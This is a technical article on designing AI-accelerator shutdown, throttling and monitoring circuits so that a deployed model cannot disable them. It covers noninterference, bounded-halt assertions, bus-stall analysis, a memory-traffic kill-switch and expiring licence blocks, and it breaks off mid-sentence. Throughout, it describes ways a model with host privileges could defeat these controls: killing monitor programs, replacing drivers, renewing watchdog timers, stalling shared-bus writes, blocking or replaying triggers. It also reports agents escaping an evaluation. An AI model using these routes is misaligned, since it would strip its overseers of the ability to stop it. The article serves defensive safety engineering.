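# Hardware isolation of shutdown and monitoring circuits from signals an AI model controls

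## What a deployed model can influence on a chip

An AI accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), is a chip that performs the large matrix multiplications behind modern AI models. It can also include safety circuits. A shutdown circuit stops computation on the chip, a rate limiter caps how fast the chip computes or moves data, and a monitoring circuit observes the workload and raises an alarm. Hardware isolation means designing these circuits so that the model running on the chip cannot disable or steer them, whatever data it processes or code it runs.

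To check such a design, engineers need two lists. The first contains the *protected signals*, which are the signals in the safety circuits that the model must not be able to influence. The second contains the *model-controlled signals*, which are all the signals on the chip that a deployed model can influence through its data, code or commands. The second list is harder to get right because a model can influence signals beyond its own inputs and outputs.

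### The parts of an accelerator

A large GPU has many identical compute units, which do the arithmetic. A program that runs on them is called a compute kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Each unit has a small, fast memory, and all the units share a larger one, the L2 cache, which holds recently used data. The cache sits between the units and the main memory. An on-chip network carries data between these parts.

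The chip's registers, the cells that hold its bits, take on new values at each tick of a clock signal. Regions such as the cache and the network may run on separate clocks. A reset signal returns registers to known starting values. Power-control logic adjusts voltages and clock speeds and switches off idle blocks.

A link called PCIe usually joins the accelerator to a host, an ordinary computer with its own processors (CPUs) and memory. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for sandboxing dangerous models, describes how the two divide the work of serving a model. The GPUs do most of the computation. The CPUs distribute incoming requests, move data between host memory and GPU memory, manage the caches of intermediate results, and handle the model's access to databases and other outside services.

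The small processors that run firmware, the built-in software a chip uses to manage itself, are less visible. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them in NVIDIA's H100. The team instrumented NVIDIA's drivers and compared the results with the company's patents. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signatures on other firmware at start-up. The GPU System Processor (GSP) then handles initialisation and manages resources. A third processor, SEC2, handles security work such as decrypting data and, the evidence suggests, proving that the GPU is genuine. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP's firmware comes as ordinary files with the driver and does jobs that the driver used to do on the CPU.

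Other vendors have similar arrangements. On AMD chips, the driver controls clocks, voltages and power rails through a power-management microcontroller, according to the Linux kernel documentation (*Core Driver Infrastructure*). *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes a microcontroller on Arm's Mali GPUs that schedules tasks and manages memory, and whose firmware is loaded by the host's driver. These processors matter for isolation because they control the clock, the power supply and the memory, and take requests from software outside the chip.

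### From register-transfer level to silicon

Engineers write a digital chip as text before they build it. The usual form is register-transfer level (RTL), a description of the chip as registers and the logic that computes each register's next value. Here, for illustration, is a one-bit register named `stop` that halts a compute unit while it holds a 1:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)                         stop <= 0;
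  else if (write && addr == 8'h10)   stop <= data[0];
```

On each clock tick, an active reset clears `stop`. Otherwise, if a write arrives at hexadecimal address 10, `stop` takes the lowest bit of the incoming data. In every other case it keeps its value. The next value of `stop` therefore depends only on `reset`, `write`, `addr`, `data[0]` and the present value of `stop`. RTL makes such dependencies explicit, so software can trace them.

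Synthesis tools translate the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires. A factory manufactures the layout in silicon, and the maker tests the finished chips. The wiring is fixed once the chip is manufactured, so software can change the values in registers but not the connections between gates.

*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum et al., 2025) compares security checks done before and after a chip is manufactured. Checks before manufacture work mainly on RTL. They can catch a flaw early enough to avoid a costly new version of the silicon, but they scale poorly to large designs and generally cannot cover several attacks in combination. Tests on real silicon run at full clock speed and can expose the effects of voltage or electromagnetic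 interference, but testers can see only a few of the chip's internal signals. Early checks are attractive for a shutdown circuit because a stray connection cannot be removed once the chip is in use.

### The threat model

In the threat model of Mickens and colleagues, the attacker is a trained, deployed model that receives inputs, computes on them and produces outputs, and that may escape its confinement "by accident or intentional malice". The accidental case deserves as much weight as the malicious one, because a workload that can disturb a circuit can do so whether or not the model intends it.

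In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) consider an adversary that may be an AI agent. It can execute code, modify its own compute kernels and interact with the host's operating system, but it can't alter the chip's hardware. They also state that no software-visible interface leads to their throttling circuits, which makes a property of the design part of the threat model. It is fair to assume that a model can't alter the silicon, but someone has to design the chip so that software has no path to the circuits, and then verify it. Ma and Forzani's experiments, which simulate how much each circuit slows a workload, assume that no such path exists.

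A model could realistically write its own compute kernels. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a group of code agents that generated, debugged and tuned kernels for NVIDIA's B200 with no hand-written GPU code. The agents started from reference implementations, a benchmark command and a small set of reusable optimisation skills, and used about 1.9 billion tokens. Results on the same family of GPU tasks were more mixed in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where kernels that agents wrote with expert direction were faster than those they wrote alone. This difference in speed matters little here, because an attempt to disturb a neighbouring circuit needs only a kernel that runs.

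What a model can influence also depends on the software around it. A model that only answers chat messages chooses tokens and little else. An agent with a command line can launch programs that use the GPU, and one with administrator rights can replace the driver. The sandbox of Mickens and colleagues would limit this influence, since the model's processor cores could not contact a GPU directly and would have to leave requests for separate supervising cores to examine. But a chip designer cannot foresee which software an operator will install years later, so it is safer to assume that the model will have wide privileges on the host but cannot alter the silicon.

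Under that assumption, a safeguard in the host's software is weak. If a monitoring program on the host watches the model and calls the driver to stop the GPU, an agent with administrator rights on the same machine could end that program, edit its configuration or replace the driver. Ma and Forzani trace the weakness to a premise of ordinary access control, that an accountable person starts every process, so authorising the person is enough to establish that the process is legitimate. An agent acts within permissions that somebody granted in good faith, but its aims may diverge from that person's. In July 2026, AI agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the AI model host, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

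The exposure extends to the chip's own controls. On an H100 in its normal mode, Gu and colleagues write, administrators of the host can freely read and modify the GPU's control and status registers over the PCIe link. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode closes most of that route. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16-megabyte window through which the host sees the registers, four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned non-zero values; with it on, 0.02% did, which still left 1,042 positions whose purpose NVIDIA has not published. (The scan tested reading only, so it does not show how many of them a host could change.)

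This mode protects a customer's virtual machine, an isolated computer implemented in software, from the company that runs the physical host. It is not a barrier against the model, because the customer's workload runs inside the virtual machine, which has full privileges to configure the GPU. An agent that took control of the virtual machine would already be inside the trusted boundary. Confidential computing also does not guarantee availability, and a shutdown circuit is useful only if it works when someone needs it.

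People can interfere with a chip too. A thief or an owner who resents a limit can open the case, replace firmware, or disturb the chip with voltage glitches and lasers. A manufacturer could build in a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan. A model might even persuade a technician to do the physical work, and Mickens and colleagues call for tamper-evident hardware and regular inspection because of this danger. Defences against people are largely physical and institutional. The main concern here is the model. Unless a person helps it, everything it does to the chip begins with data, code or commands, which enter through connections that the designer can list.

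### Three kinds of model-controlled signal

**Data and addresses.** The numbers that a model processes pass through the compute units, caches, network and memory, so the wires that carry them are model-controlled without exception. Addresses are easier to overlook. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. In the training software behind *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the experts sit on different GPUs, so the router's choice determines which GPU receives a token's data. It also determines where the data lie in memory. If $M_i$ is the number of rows that expert $i$ receives, the software packs the rows together, and those of expert $j$ end at the offset

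$$o_j = M_1 + M_2 + \dots + M_j.$$

With five rows for the first expert and three for the second, the boundaries fall at 5 and 8. If one of the first expert's rows goes to the second instead, the first boundary moves to 4 and the second stays at 8. A change in the numbers inside the model can therefore move a memory boundary without any hostile code. A deployed model of the same design routes its tokens in the same way.

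The software caps the total number of rows each GPU accepts. The cap covers all the experts on a GPU together, so a single expert can still take several times its balanced share if the others receive few rows (roughly five times, for a GPU with four experts and 25% spare capacity). Such a cap limits the model's influence but doesn't remove it. A model that writes its own kernels has more influence, since its code can compute any address and only the memory-protection hardware determines which accesses succeed.

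**Commands and register writes.** An agent can write a program that runs on the host and calls the driver, which can then write to a register on the chip over the PCIe link. In *e-GPU* (2025), an open-source GPU design for small devices, the host resets, starts and halts the accelerator through a set of registers that it accesses like ordinary memory. If the `stop` register above sat behind such an interface, an agent with driver access would control `write`, `addr` and `data`, and could lift the stop with a single write of 0.

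Many commands reach the hardware indirectly, through firmware. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command in the traffic between NVIDIA's driver and the GSP, and AMD's driver likewise changes clocks and voltages through a microcontroller. A valid signature shows who wrote the firmware, but signed firmware still carries out the driver's requests, so a designer has to treat a firmware processor's outputs as model-controlled unless there is evidence that they are not.

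Code on the compute units can affect control logic without writing to a register. In *e-GPU*, each compute unit sends an event to the power controller when it finishes its work, and the controller switches that unit off. Whoever writes a compute kernel decides when it ends, and therefore when the power controller acts. This is a sensible way to save energy, but it also creates a direct logical path from the workload to the power controls.

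A model can indirectly influence a chip's power draw, heat output and running time, because all three vary with what the model computes. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that an A100's power draw varied by up to 67% across matrix multiplications of the same size when only the values in the matrices changed.

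A chip's power draw can in turn change its clock frequency. In *FinGraV* (2024), the first few runs of a large, compute-heavy multiplication pushed power high enough for the power-management firmware to lower the chip's frequency. The Olmo-core team saw the same response on NVIDIA's B300. Under very large workloads near the board's power limit, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and median throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations a second.

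Together these results suggest that the values in a matrix affect power, which in turn affects clock speed. None of these studies measured the whole chain at once. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* comes closest, with another B300 test that held the size and layout of the matrices fixed and changed only the weights. A grouped multiplication took 31.1 milliseconds with normally distributed random weights and 18.9 with zeros, a drop of 39%. With zeros, a single dense multiplication took 21% less time. But this was one run in a fixed order, without records of power or clock speed, and the paper does not name a cause. It also cites experiments on an A100, at a matrix size chosen to avoid consistent throttling, in which the values changed the power but not the average running time. This is consistent with the idea that values affect speed mainly when a chip is near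 its power limit, but does not prove it.

For the list of model-controlled signals, the exact mechanism matters less than where such effects re-enter the logic. The list should include the reading of a power or temperature sensor, the clock speed that firmware derives from it, and the cycle on which a result arrives. Engineers can trace the digital path from the sensor's output to the clock controller in the RTL. The RTL does not describe the path from the multipliers to the sensor, which is a physical coupling through the power supply and the silicon.

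## What it means for a circuit to be separate

After engineers list the protected signals and the signals the model controls, they have to define what counts as separation between them. Separation has at least four meanings in chip design, and a design can satisfy one but not another. One meaning is that the two circuits have no wire in common. Under access control, they can share a path, but hardware checks each request on it. Noninterference means that the model's signals can't affect the protected ones, however the circuits are wired. Guaranteed response means that the safety circuit can do its job within a fixed time, whatever the model does.

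### Wires and permissions

The absence of a shared wire is the easiest property to check. Software starts at a protected signal and traces the RTL backwards through every gate and register that feeds it. If the trace meets no model-controlled signal, the model can affect the protected signal only through physical coupling. Few safety circuits pass this test, because they usually share a clock, a reset or a bus with the rest of the chip. The test also fails some circuits where the model is connected to the protected signal but cannot influence it. For example, if a model-controlled signal enters an AND gate whose other input is always 0, the gate's output stays at 0 whatever the model does.

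Access control allows a shared path but limits who may use it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define it as requiring every operation to be consistent with the requester's rights. On a chip, a small circuit on the bus might compare the identity attached to each write with a list of permitted senders, and discard any write to the `stop` register from a compute unit.

Such a rule applies to one request at a time. In their survey *Hardware Information Flow Tracking*, Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner (2021) point out that access lists don't limit where information goes after an authorised party receives it. Access lists also don't limit whose commands an authorised party carries out. If only a firmware processor may write to `stop`, but the firmware carries out the driver's requests, a model with driver access can have the firmware clear `stop` even though the rules permit every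 operation involved.

### Noninterference

Noninterference closes this gap because it concerns effects, whatever route they take. The original definition, by Goguen and Meseguer, was about secrecy on shared computers: removing the commands of users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe. For a safety circuit, the commands are the model's and the thing observed is the protected signal. Let $y$ be a protected output, $T$ the trusted inputs (an operator's stop line, for example) and $M$ the model-controlled inputs, so that the circuit computes $y = f(T, M)$. Noninterference requires

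$$\forall T, M, M': \quad f(T, M) = f(T, M').$$

If the trusted inputs stay fixed, the output stays the same no matter how the model's inputs change. Security engineers call $M$ the source and $y$ the sink.

A single counterexample refutes the property. In the one-bit `stop` register from the previous section, we can count `reset` and the register's present value as trusted. When `reset` is 0 and `stop` is 1, the next value of `stop` is 1 if the model writes nothing and 0 if it writes a 0 to address 10. The trusted inputs are the same in both cases but the output differs, so the register does not have the property. Proving the property takes more work, because it has to hold for every combination of inputs. Here the model controls ten bits (`write`, the eight bits of `addr`, and `data[0]`), which gives 1,024 settings of $M$ for each setting of $T$, and each further bit doubles that number.

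Chips also have memory. A model could change a configuration register now, and the effect on the shutdown circuit could appear a million cycles later. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, therefore extend the definition to sequences of clock cycles. Consider any two runs of the chip that start from the same state, and write $T(k)$ and $T'(k)$ for their trusted inputs at cycle $k$. Then

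$$\forall K: \quad \big(\forall k \le K:\ T(k) = T'(k)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; y(K) = y'(K).$$

If the trusted inputs agree up to cycle $K$, the outputs must agree at cycle $K$, however much the model's inputs differ. (Fan and colleagues state the formula for a secret that must not reach an attacker. It has the same form when model-controlled inputs take the place of the secret.)

Because the outputs must match at every cycle, a signal that arrives one cycle late breaks the rule. Hu and colleagues call this kind of influence a timing flow. In their example, a memory read's "valid" signal always arrives, but it arrives sooner when the data are in the cache. If a shutdown circuit waited for such a signal, the model could change when the shutdown happens by changing what the cache holds. An engineer who compared only the final values would miss this. The formula covers only what the RTL describes,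 so it leaves out heat and supply voltage unless the designer includes sensor readings among the inputs.

### Influence and knowledge

The requirement so far has been integrity, which means that the model must not influence the safety circuit. Confidentiality means that the model must not learn the circuit's state. The same formula expresses both, with the source and the sink swapped. Hu and colleagues use "isolation" only for a ban on flows in both directions.

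A shutdown circuit cannot be completely hidden from the model, because its stop signal has to reach the compute units. Similarly, any program that can measure its own speed can detect a rate limiter. Some secrecy can still help, since a model that could read a monitoring circuit's alarm threshold might keep its activity just below it. But learning a circuit's state does not disable the circuit, so preventing the model from altering the circuit (integrity) matters more than secrecy.

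Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* describes two forms of damage to integrity. Contamination means untrusted information reaches a trusted output. Suppression means the output no longer carries all the information about the correct result. A program that outputs the pair $(t, u)$, where $t$ is trusted and $u$ is untrusted, has a contaminated output, but anyone can still read $t$ from it. A program that combines $t$ with random noise suppresses $t$ without any untrusted input.

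A circuit can satisfy noninterference and still not work. Suppose a design error leaves the stop signal permanently at 0. The model has no effect on that signal, so the circuit satisfies the formula, but it never stops the chip. Noninterference establishes only that the model is not the cause of a failure.

### The one-sided requirement

Noninterference can also be stricter than a shutdown circuit needs. Let $T = 1$ mean that the trusted inputs demand a stop, and let $y = 1$ stop the chip. Here are two ways of combining $T$ with a single model-controlled bit $M$:

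| $T$ | $M$ | $y = T$ OR $M$ | $y = T$ AND $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both circuits fail noninterference, since in each of them $M$ can change $y$ while $T$ stays the same. Both also allow suppression, because the model can choose a value of $M$ that hides the value of $T$. Neither property distinguishes the two circuits, but their consequences are very different. With the OR gate, the model can stop the chip when nobody requested a stop, but it cannot prevent one. With the AND gate, it can block every stop by holding $M$ at 0.

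A model that can cause a stop is a nuisance. It can interrupt other people's work, and an operator who sees many false stops may be tempted to loosen the limits or disconnect the circuit. A model that can prevent a stop is the real danger, and nobody may notice the fault until they need the circuit. This suggests a one-sided requirement: whenever the trusted inputs demand a stop, the chip halts within $N$ cycles, whatever the model does. Let $d(k) = 1$ when the trusted inputs demand a stop at cycle $k$, and $h(j) = 1$ when the chip is halted at cycle $j$. Then in every run,

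$$\forall k: \quad d(k) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j \in \{k, \dots, k+N\}:\ h(j) = 1.$$

A usable version would also require the chip to stay halted until a trusted input releases it. Otherwise, the model could resume one cycle later. The designer chooses $N$. At 1 GHz, a cycle lasts one nanosecond, so $N = 1{,}000$ allows one microsecond.

Engineers can write this requirement as an ordinary assertion, a statement that a simulator or a proof tool checks against the design:

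```
assert property (@(posedge clk) demand |-> ##[0:1000] halted);
```

If `demand` is 1 on some clock tick, `halted` must be 1 on that tick or on one of the next 1,000. The model does not appear in this assertion. To cover whatever the model does, the engineer leaves the model-controlled inputs free to take any value and requires the assertion to hold in every run.

A recording of one run is enough to show that a chip violates this assertion. Someone can find the tick at which `demand` became 1, count 1,000 cycles and check `halted`. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a trace property, where a trace is the record of a single run. One of their examples is guaranteed service, which requires that every request eventually gets a response. The fixed limit makes a violation much easier to recognise, because if the rule only required a response "eventually", one could always still come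 later.

No single run can violate noninterference. If `stop` changes from 1 to 0 in a recording, the recording alone doesn't show whether it would also have changed with other inputs from the model. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties". A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, but it would be a poor standard for a shutdown circuit because a hostile model could try to trigger the rare slow case.

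Engineers can check noninterference directly by giving two copies of the design the same trusted inputs, letting the model-controlled inputs of each vary independently, and having a tool search for a cycle at which the protected outputs differ. Fan and colleagues describe this as a standard method. It doubles the circuit the tool has to analyse. Taint tracking avoids this by using a single copy and attaching to each signal a bit that records possible influence from the model-controlled inputs. The one-sided requirement needs neither technique, and engineers can add it to the functional tests they already run.

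If the model can keep `demand` at 0, the assertion may hold in every run without protecting anyone.

### A watchdog timer and a thermal cut-off

A watchdog timer is a counter that stops or restarts a system when it reaches zero. Usually, the supervised program writes to the timer at intervals, and each write resets the counter to its starting value. If the program crashes, the writes stop and the counter reaches zero. If the counter starts at 1,000 cycles, a program that writes every 900 cycles can put off the stop indefinitely.

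This circuit passes an access-control check, because the program has permission to write to the timer. It fails noninterference, because the chip continues in a run with the writes and stops in an otherwise identical run without them. The assertion that the chip halts within $N$ cycles of the counter reaching zero holds in both runs, but in the run with the writes the counter never reaches zero. The timer protects against crashes, which is its usual purpose, but not against a model that is running well and doing harm. Fixing this would require moving the restart signal from $M$ to $T$, so that only someone outside the model's control can renew the timer.

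An over-temperature cut-off halts the chip when a sensor's reading exceeds a limit. The workload influences that reading, because a chip's heat output depends on what it computes. If the designer counts the reading as part of $M$, the cut-off necessarily fails noninterference, because it must respond to the workload's heat to be useful. The designer can document the sensor's path as a deliberate exception, known as an endorsement, and apply noninterference to the other things that determine a stop, such as the temperature limit, the sensor's calibration, the bit that enables the circuit, and the clock on which it runs. The one-sided requirement is then that the chip halts within $N$ cycles whenever the reading exceeds the limit.

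The model can influence `demand` in both circuits. It can keep the watchdog from triggering a stop with an occasional write and otherwise do anything, but it can avoid the thermal cut-off only by keeping the reading below the limit. If the sensor is accurate and well placed, a reading below the limit means the chip is cool, as the designer intended. Whether the reading follows the hottest part of the chip depends on the physical hardware, which neither formula describes.

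### A stop command on a shared bus

An operator's stop command might travel over the same on-chip bus as the model's data. Arm's AXI is a common standard for such buses. Managers, such as processors and accelerators, send requests to subordinates, such as memory controllers, and an interconnect between them decides which manager's request goes next. To write, a manager sends an address request and then the data. After forwarding the request, the interconnect typically reserves the write-data channel for that manager until all the data have passed. AXI4, a widely used version of the standard, forbids mixing the data of two writes and sets no limit on how long a manager may take to supply its data.

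Meza, Restuccia and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Third-Party Hardware Modules via Information Flow Tracking*, used information-flow tracking to look for stalls that the standard permits. On their Xilinx chip, two DMA engines, which copy data without a processor's help, wrote to one memory controller through Xilinx's own interconnect, which served them in turn. If both engines request a write and the interconnect forwards engine A's request first, engine B has to wait for A's data to pass, even when its own data are ready. The standard allows engine A to delay its data indefinitely.

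To detect late write data, the designer sets a maximum delay for each manager. A small extra circuit, the trigger module, monitors the manager's writes and signals whether the manager is idle, supplying data within the limit, or supplying it late. The test checks that no write data from the manager reaches the interconnect while the trigger module signals lateness. The team used a commercial tool, Radix-S, to add tracking logic to the design, then simulated it with DMA engines modified to stall for programmable lengths of time. The check failed every time a stall exceeded the limit.

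The method finds stalls that Meza and colleagues planted, in the runs that they simulated. It is less clear how much the flow tracking contributes, because the trigger module already measures the delay and a plain assertion on its output might catch the same stalls. They leave a comparison with ordinary simulation to future work.

In *Cut and Forward*, Restuccia and Kastner (2022) found that a Xilinx neural-network accelerator causes such stalls in normal operation. They also ran a time-critical signal-processing task that shared memory with a second neural-network accelerator and a DMA engine. With the DMA engine idle, the task took 52 microseconds on average. When they configured the engine to stall indefinitely, the task never finished and the neural network processed no frames. Access control does not prevent this, since the stalling device can stay within its permitted memory regions.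 AXI also cannot cancel a request, so only a full reset of the bus network would have cleared the stall.

None of these experiments included a stop command, but under the rules of the bus, a write to `stop` has to wait if it must leave the interconnect through the same port as a stalled write. Meanwhile the compute units can keep working on data they already hold. A model would not need to send anything malformed to cause this. Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) note in *AXI-REALM* that long delays arise in practice when a DMA engine copies data from a slow source, and a program on an accelerator may well be able to order such a copy. The evidence comes from programmable chips (FPGAs) and embedded systems. Makers of data-centre GPUs publish little about the chips' internal networks, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these GPUs has this weakness.

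Benz and colleagues distinguish spatial isolation, where one application cannot change another's data, from temporal isolation, where it cannot cause a malfunction by blocking a shared resource. A bus with access control gives the stop command only spatial isolation. The model never writes to `stop`, but it can affect the cycle on which the operator's write arrives, so noninterference fails. The one-sided requirement also fails, because no $N$ is large enough when a stall can last indefinitely.

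Buffers can limit how long a stalled write holds the channel. In store and forward, the interconnect holds each write until all its data have arrived, and only then reserves the channel. In Restuccia and Kastner's tests, this kept the critical task running when the DMA engine stalled, but the task took 78 microseconds instead of 52, and the interconnect used twice as many lookup tables, the basic logic cells of an FPGA. Their design splits a long write into pieces of $C$ words and forwards each piece once it is complete. With $C = 4$, the task took 54 microseconds whether or not the DMA engine stalled, and the interconnect used about 5% more lookup tables than it did without protection.

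Restuccia and Kastner also derive a worst-case time for a write when $P$ managers take turns:

$$\delta = P\,d + C\,b,$$

where $d$ is the longest time that one write takes without buffering and $b$ is the time to buffer one word, generally one cycle. With eight managers, $d = 300$ cycles and $C = 16$ (values chosen for illustration), a write completes within 2,416 cycles. A designer could add the time that the shutdown circuit needs to halt the chip, and the sum would be a defensible $N$. Benz and colleagues combine a write buffer with a budget for the amount of data that each manager may send in a given period. On their test system, splitting long transfers into short ones cut a critical processor's memory delay from 266 cycles to 11, and the whole mechanism took up less than 2% of the chip's area.

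With such a limit in place, a stop command on a shared bus can meet the one-sided requirement. The command still fails noninterference, because other traffic can shift its arrival by some number of cycles, but the shift is harmless if $N$ is short enough for the purpose. A dedicated wire from a trusted pin to the shutdown circuit would remove the shared queue, provided the model cannot influence the device that drives the pin.

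## Shutdown circuits: stop on command or stop on silence

A dedicated wire keeps an operator's stop command out of the model's traffic, but the wire can break and the device that drives it can fail. The designer of a shutdown circuit therefore has to choose what the chip does when no message arrives. A circuit that stops the chip only on command leaves it running, while one that requires renewed permission to continue stops it when the last permission expires.

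Stopping on silence is a fail-safe default because a failure or loss of contact also leads to a stop. Train brakes work this way. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so the brakes engage if the pipe bursts.

Suppose a model can block a valid message but can't produce one. Blocking a stop command then keeps the chip running, as with the AND gate of the previous section, while blocking a permission to run stops the chip, as with the OR gate.

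Stop on silence assumes that stopping is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that another system has to take over some tasks, such as driving, after a shutdown. A chip that does such work needs a backup before it can safely stop on silence.

### A stop command in the memory traffic

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a circuit that stops a GPU on command. A trusted monitor outside the GPU decides when to intervene and sends a 64-byte trigger. A small module on the chip watches the bus that carries writes from the cache towards main memory. When it detects a trigger among the writes, it disables or slows the GPU's computation. Neither the operating system nor the model can detect the module's tap on the bus, and software has no interface for bypassing the module.

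Any program can write 64 bytes to memory, so the module has to distinguish a genuine trigger from other data. It uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard method for encrypting and authenticating messages. ChaCha20 turns a secret key into a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the message to encrypt it. Poly1305 computes a 16-byte tag from the encrypted message and the key. The chip stores the same key, recomputes the tag and accepts the trigger only if the two tags match. A sender without the key would have to guess the tag, and each guess has about a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right.

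The chip also keeps a replay counter, because a copy of a genuine trigger still has a genuine tag. With such a counter, each message usually carries a higher number than the last, and the receiver rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted.

Replay matters here because Forzani also tested "toggle semantics", a term that suggests one trigger switches the restriction on and the next switches it off. Without the counter, a model that had recorded an earlier trigger could write it to memory again and lift the restriction. The counter must keep its value through power loss and resets, or old triggers would become valid again. The stopped state must also survive a reset, since an agent with driver access can often reset the chip.

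A toggle also makes it risky for the operator to resend a trigger that wasn't confirmed, because the second trigger would restart the chip if the first had stopped it. Separate "stop" and "resume" commands would avoid this.

Forzani implemented the circuit in RTL for two open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones and toggled correctly. Authentication took about 1,376 cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at 1 GHz. The circuit would take up less than one millionth of a GPU's area. If area is roughly proportional to the number of transistors, that is under 80,000 transistors on a chip like NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion. These results are for an RTL design, not a manufactured chip, and they don't show that a trigger will reach the tap.

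For a trigger to reach the tap, some program has to write it to the GPU's memory, and the cache has to pass the write on. A model with administrator rights on the host could end the program that receives the trigger or discard the message before it reaches the GPU. Many caches also hold newly written data until they need the space, so a trigger could be delayed there or overwritten before it reached the bus. Forzani also tried hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences that only a full run of a transformer can decode, but found that both the sentences and the decoding leave detectable traces.

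Ma and Forzani acknowledge that a model or a hostile person may try to intercept or block a trigger sent from outside the chip. They require the trigger's path to lie within the same trust domain as the circuits it controls. A path through the host's software and the GPU's memory does not meet that condition if the model controls the host. In the terms of the previous section, the chip may well halt within $N$ cycles of `demand` becoming 1, but a model that controls the host can keep `demand` at 0.

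Regular tests would reveal some of this interference. Encrypting the triggers helps because the model can't read one to find out whether it is a test. But a failed test only shows that the switch does not work, and the chip continues to run until someone finds another way to stop it.

### A licence that runs out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the opposite default. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would sit throughout an accelerator, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs to work. One block might contain a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without recent permission, the block would stop working and the chip's computations would go wrong. The design has no RTL implementation or test chip.

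Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is 0, so the logic it controls is off.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring, and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
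5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation then subtracts one, and at 0 the logic halts.

Some notation makes the guarantee easier to see. Let $a_k$ be the allowance at cycle $k$ and $L$ the amount that a licence adds. Let $v_k = 1$ if the block accepts a licence on that cycle, and $u_k = 1$ if it performs an operation, which it can do only while $a_k > 0$. Then

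$$a_0 = 0, \qquad a_{k+1} = a_k + L\,v_k - u_k.$$

Because the allowance never falls below zero, adding up all the cycles before $K$ gives

$$\sum_{k<K} u_k \;\le\; L \sum_{k<K} v_k.$$

The block never performs more than $L$ operations for each licence it has accepted. The circuit does not satisfy noninterference, because the workload determines how fast the allowance falls, but the limit holds for any workload. The circuit works like the watchdog timer in the previous section, except that the model cannot produce the signal that restarts the counter.

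The nonce prevents replay, since an old licence does not match a new nonce. Suppose there are a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block uses two licences a day for five years. That makes about $3.65 \times 10^{13}$ licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about $10^{-25}$. (Petrie gives almost the same total but writes 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make it ten times smaller.)

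*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing scheme that uses increasing licence numbers instead of nonces. The chip must store the last number in secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie's main design does not need this memory, and an attacker gains nothing by turning the chip off, because the allowance returns to 0.

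Public-key signatures have an advantage over the shared key in Forzani's circuit. A shared key lets anyone who extracts it from the chip forge messages, whereas a public key can check a signature but not create one. The signature circuit is also most of the block. Compact versions need about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a complete block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100-sized chip, the share is

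$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.005 = 0.5\%.$$

This counts only transistors. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks would also complicate logic placement and wire routing, but nobody has published a layout that shows by how much.

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one weakness would not unlock the whole chip. One variant replaces the random number with a block's identity and a licence counter, stored in antifuses, bits the chip can write only once. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block. If an attacker cut that supply, the counter might stop advancing and an old licence could work again.

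Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, the nonce specifies 50 of them, and a valid licence contains their values. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows at most 5,000 bits, so an average nonce specifies 25 unknown ones. Petrie estimates that an attacker would need $2^{25}$ guesses, or about a year at one guess per second. This estimate looks too high if the attacker can get a new nonce for each guess, because some nonces specify fewer unknown bits. The attacker then knows or correctly guesses each bit with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$. All 50 bits are correct with probability $(3/4)^{50}$, so the average attack takes about 1.8 million guesses, or three weeks at the same rate.

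### Why the licence path can be hostile

Nonces and licences have to travel between the blocks and the authoriser. Petrie suggests that a microcontroller on the chip could collect and distribute them, and the messages would then pass through the owner's computers. A model with full privileges on the host could interfere at many points along this path. The design allows for this by treating everything outside a block as untrusted:

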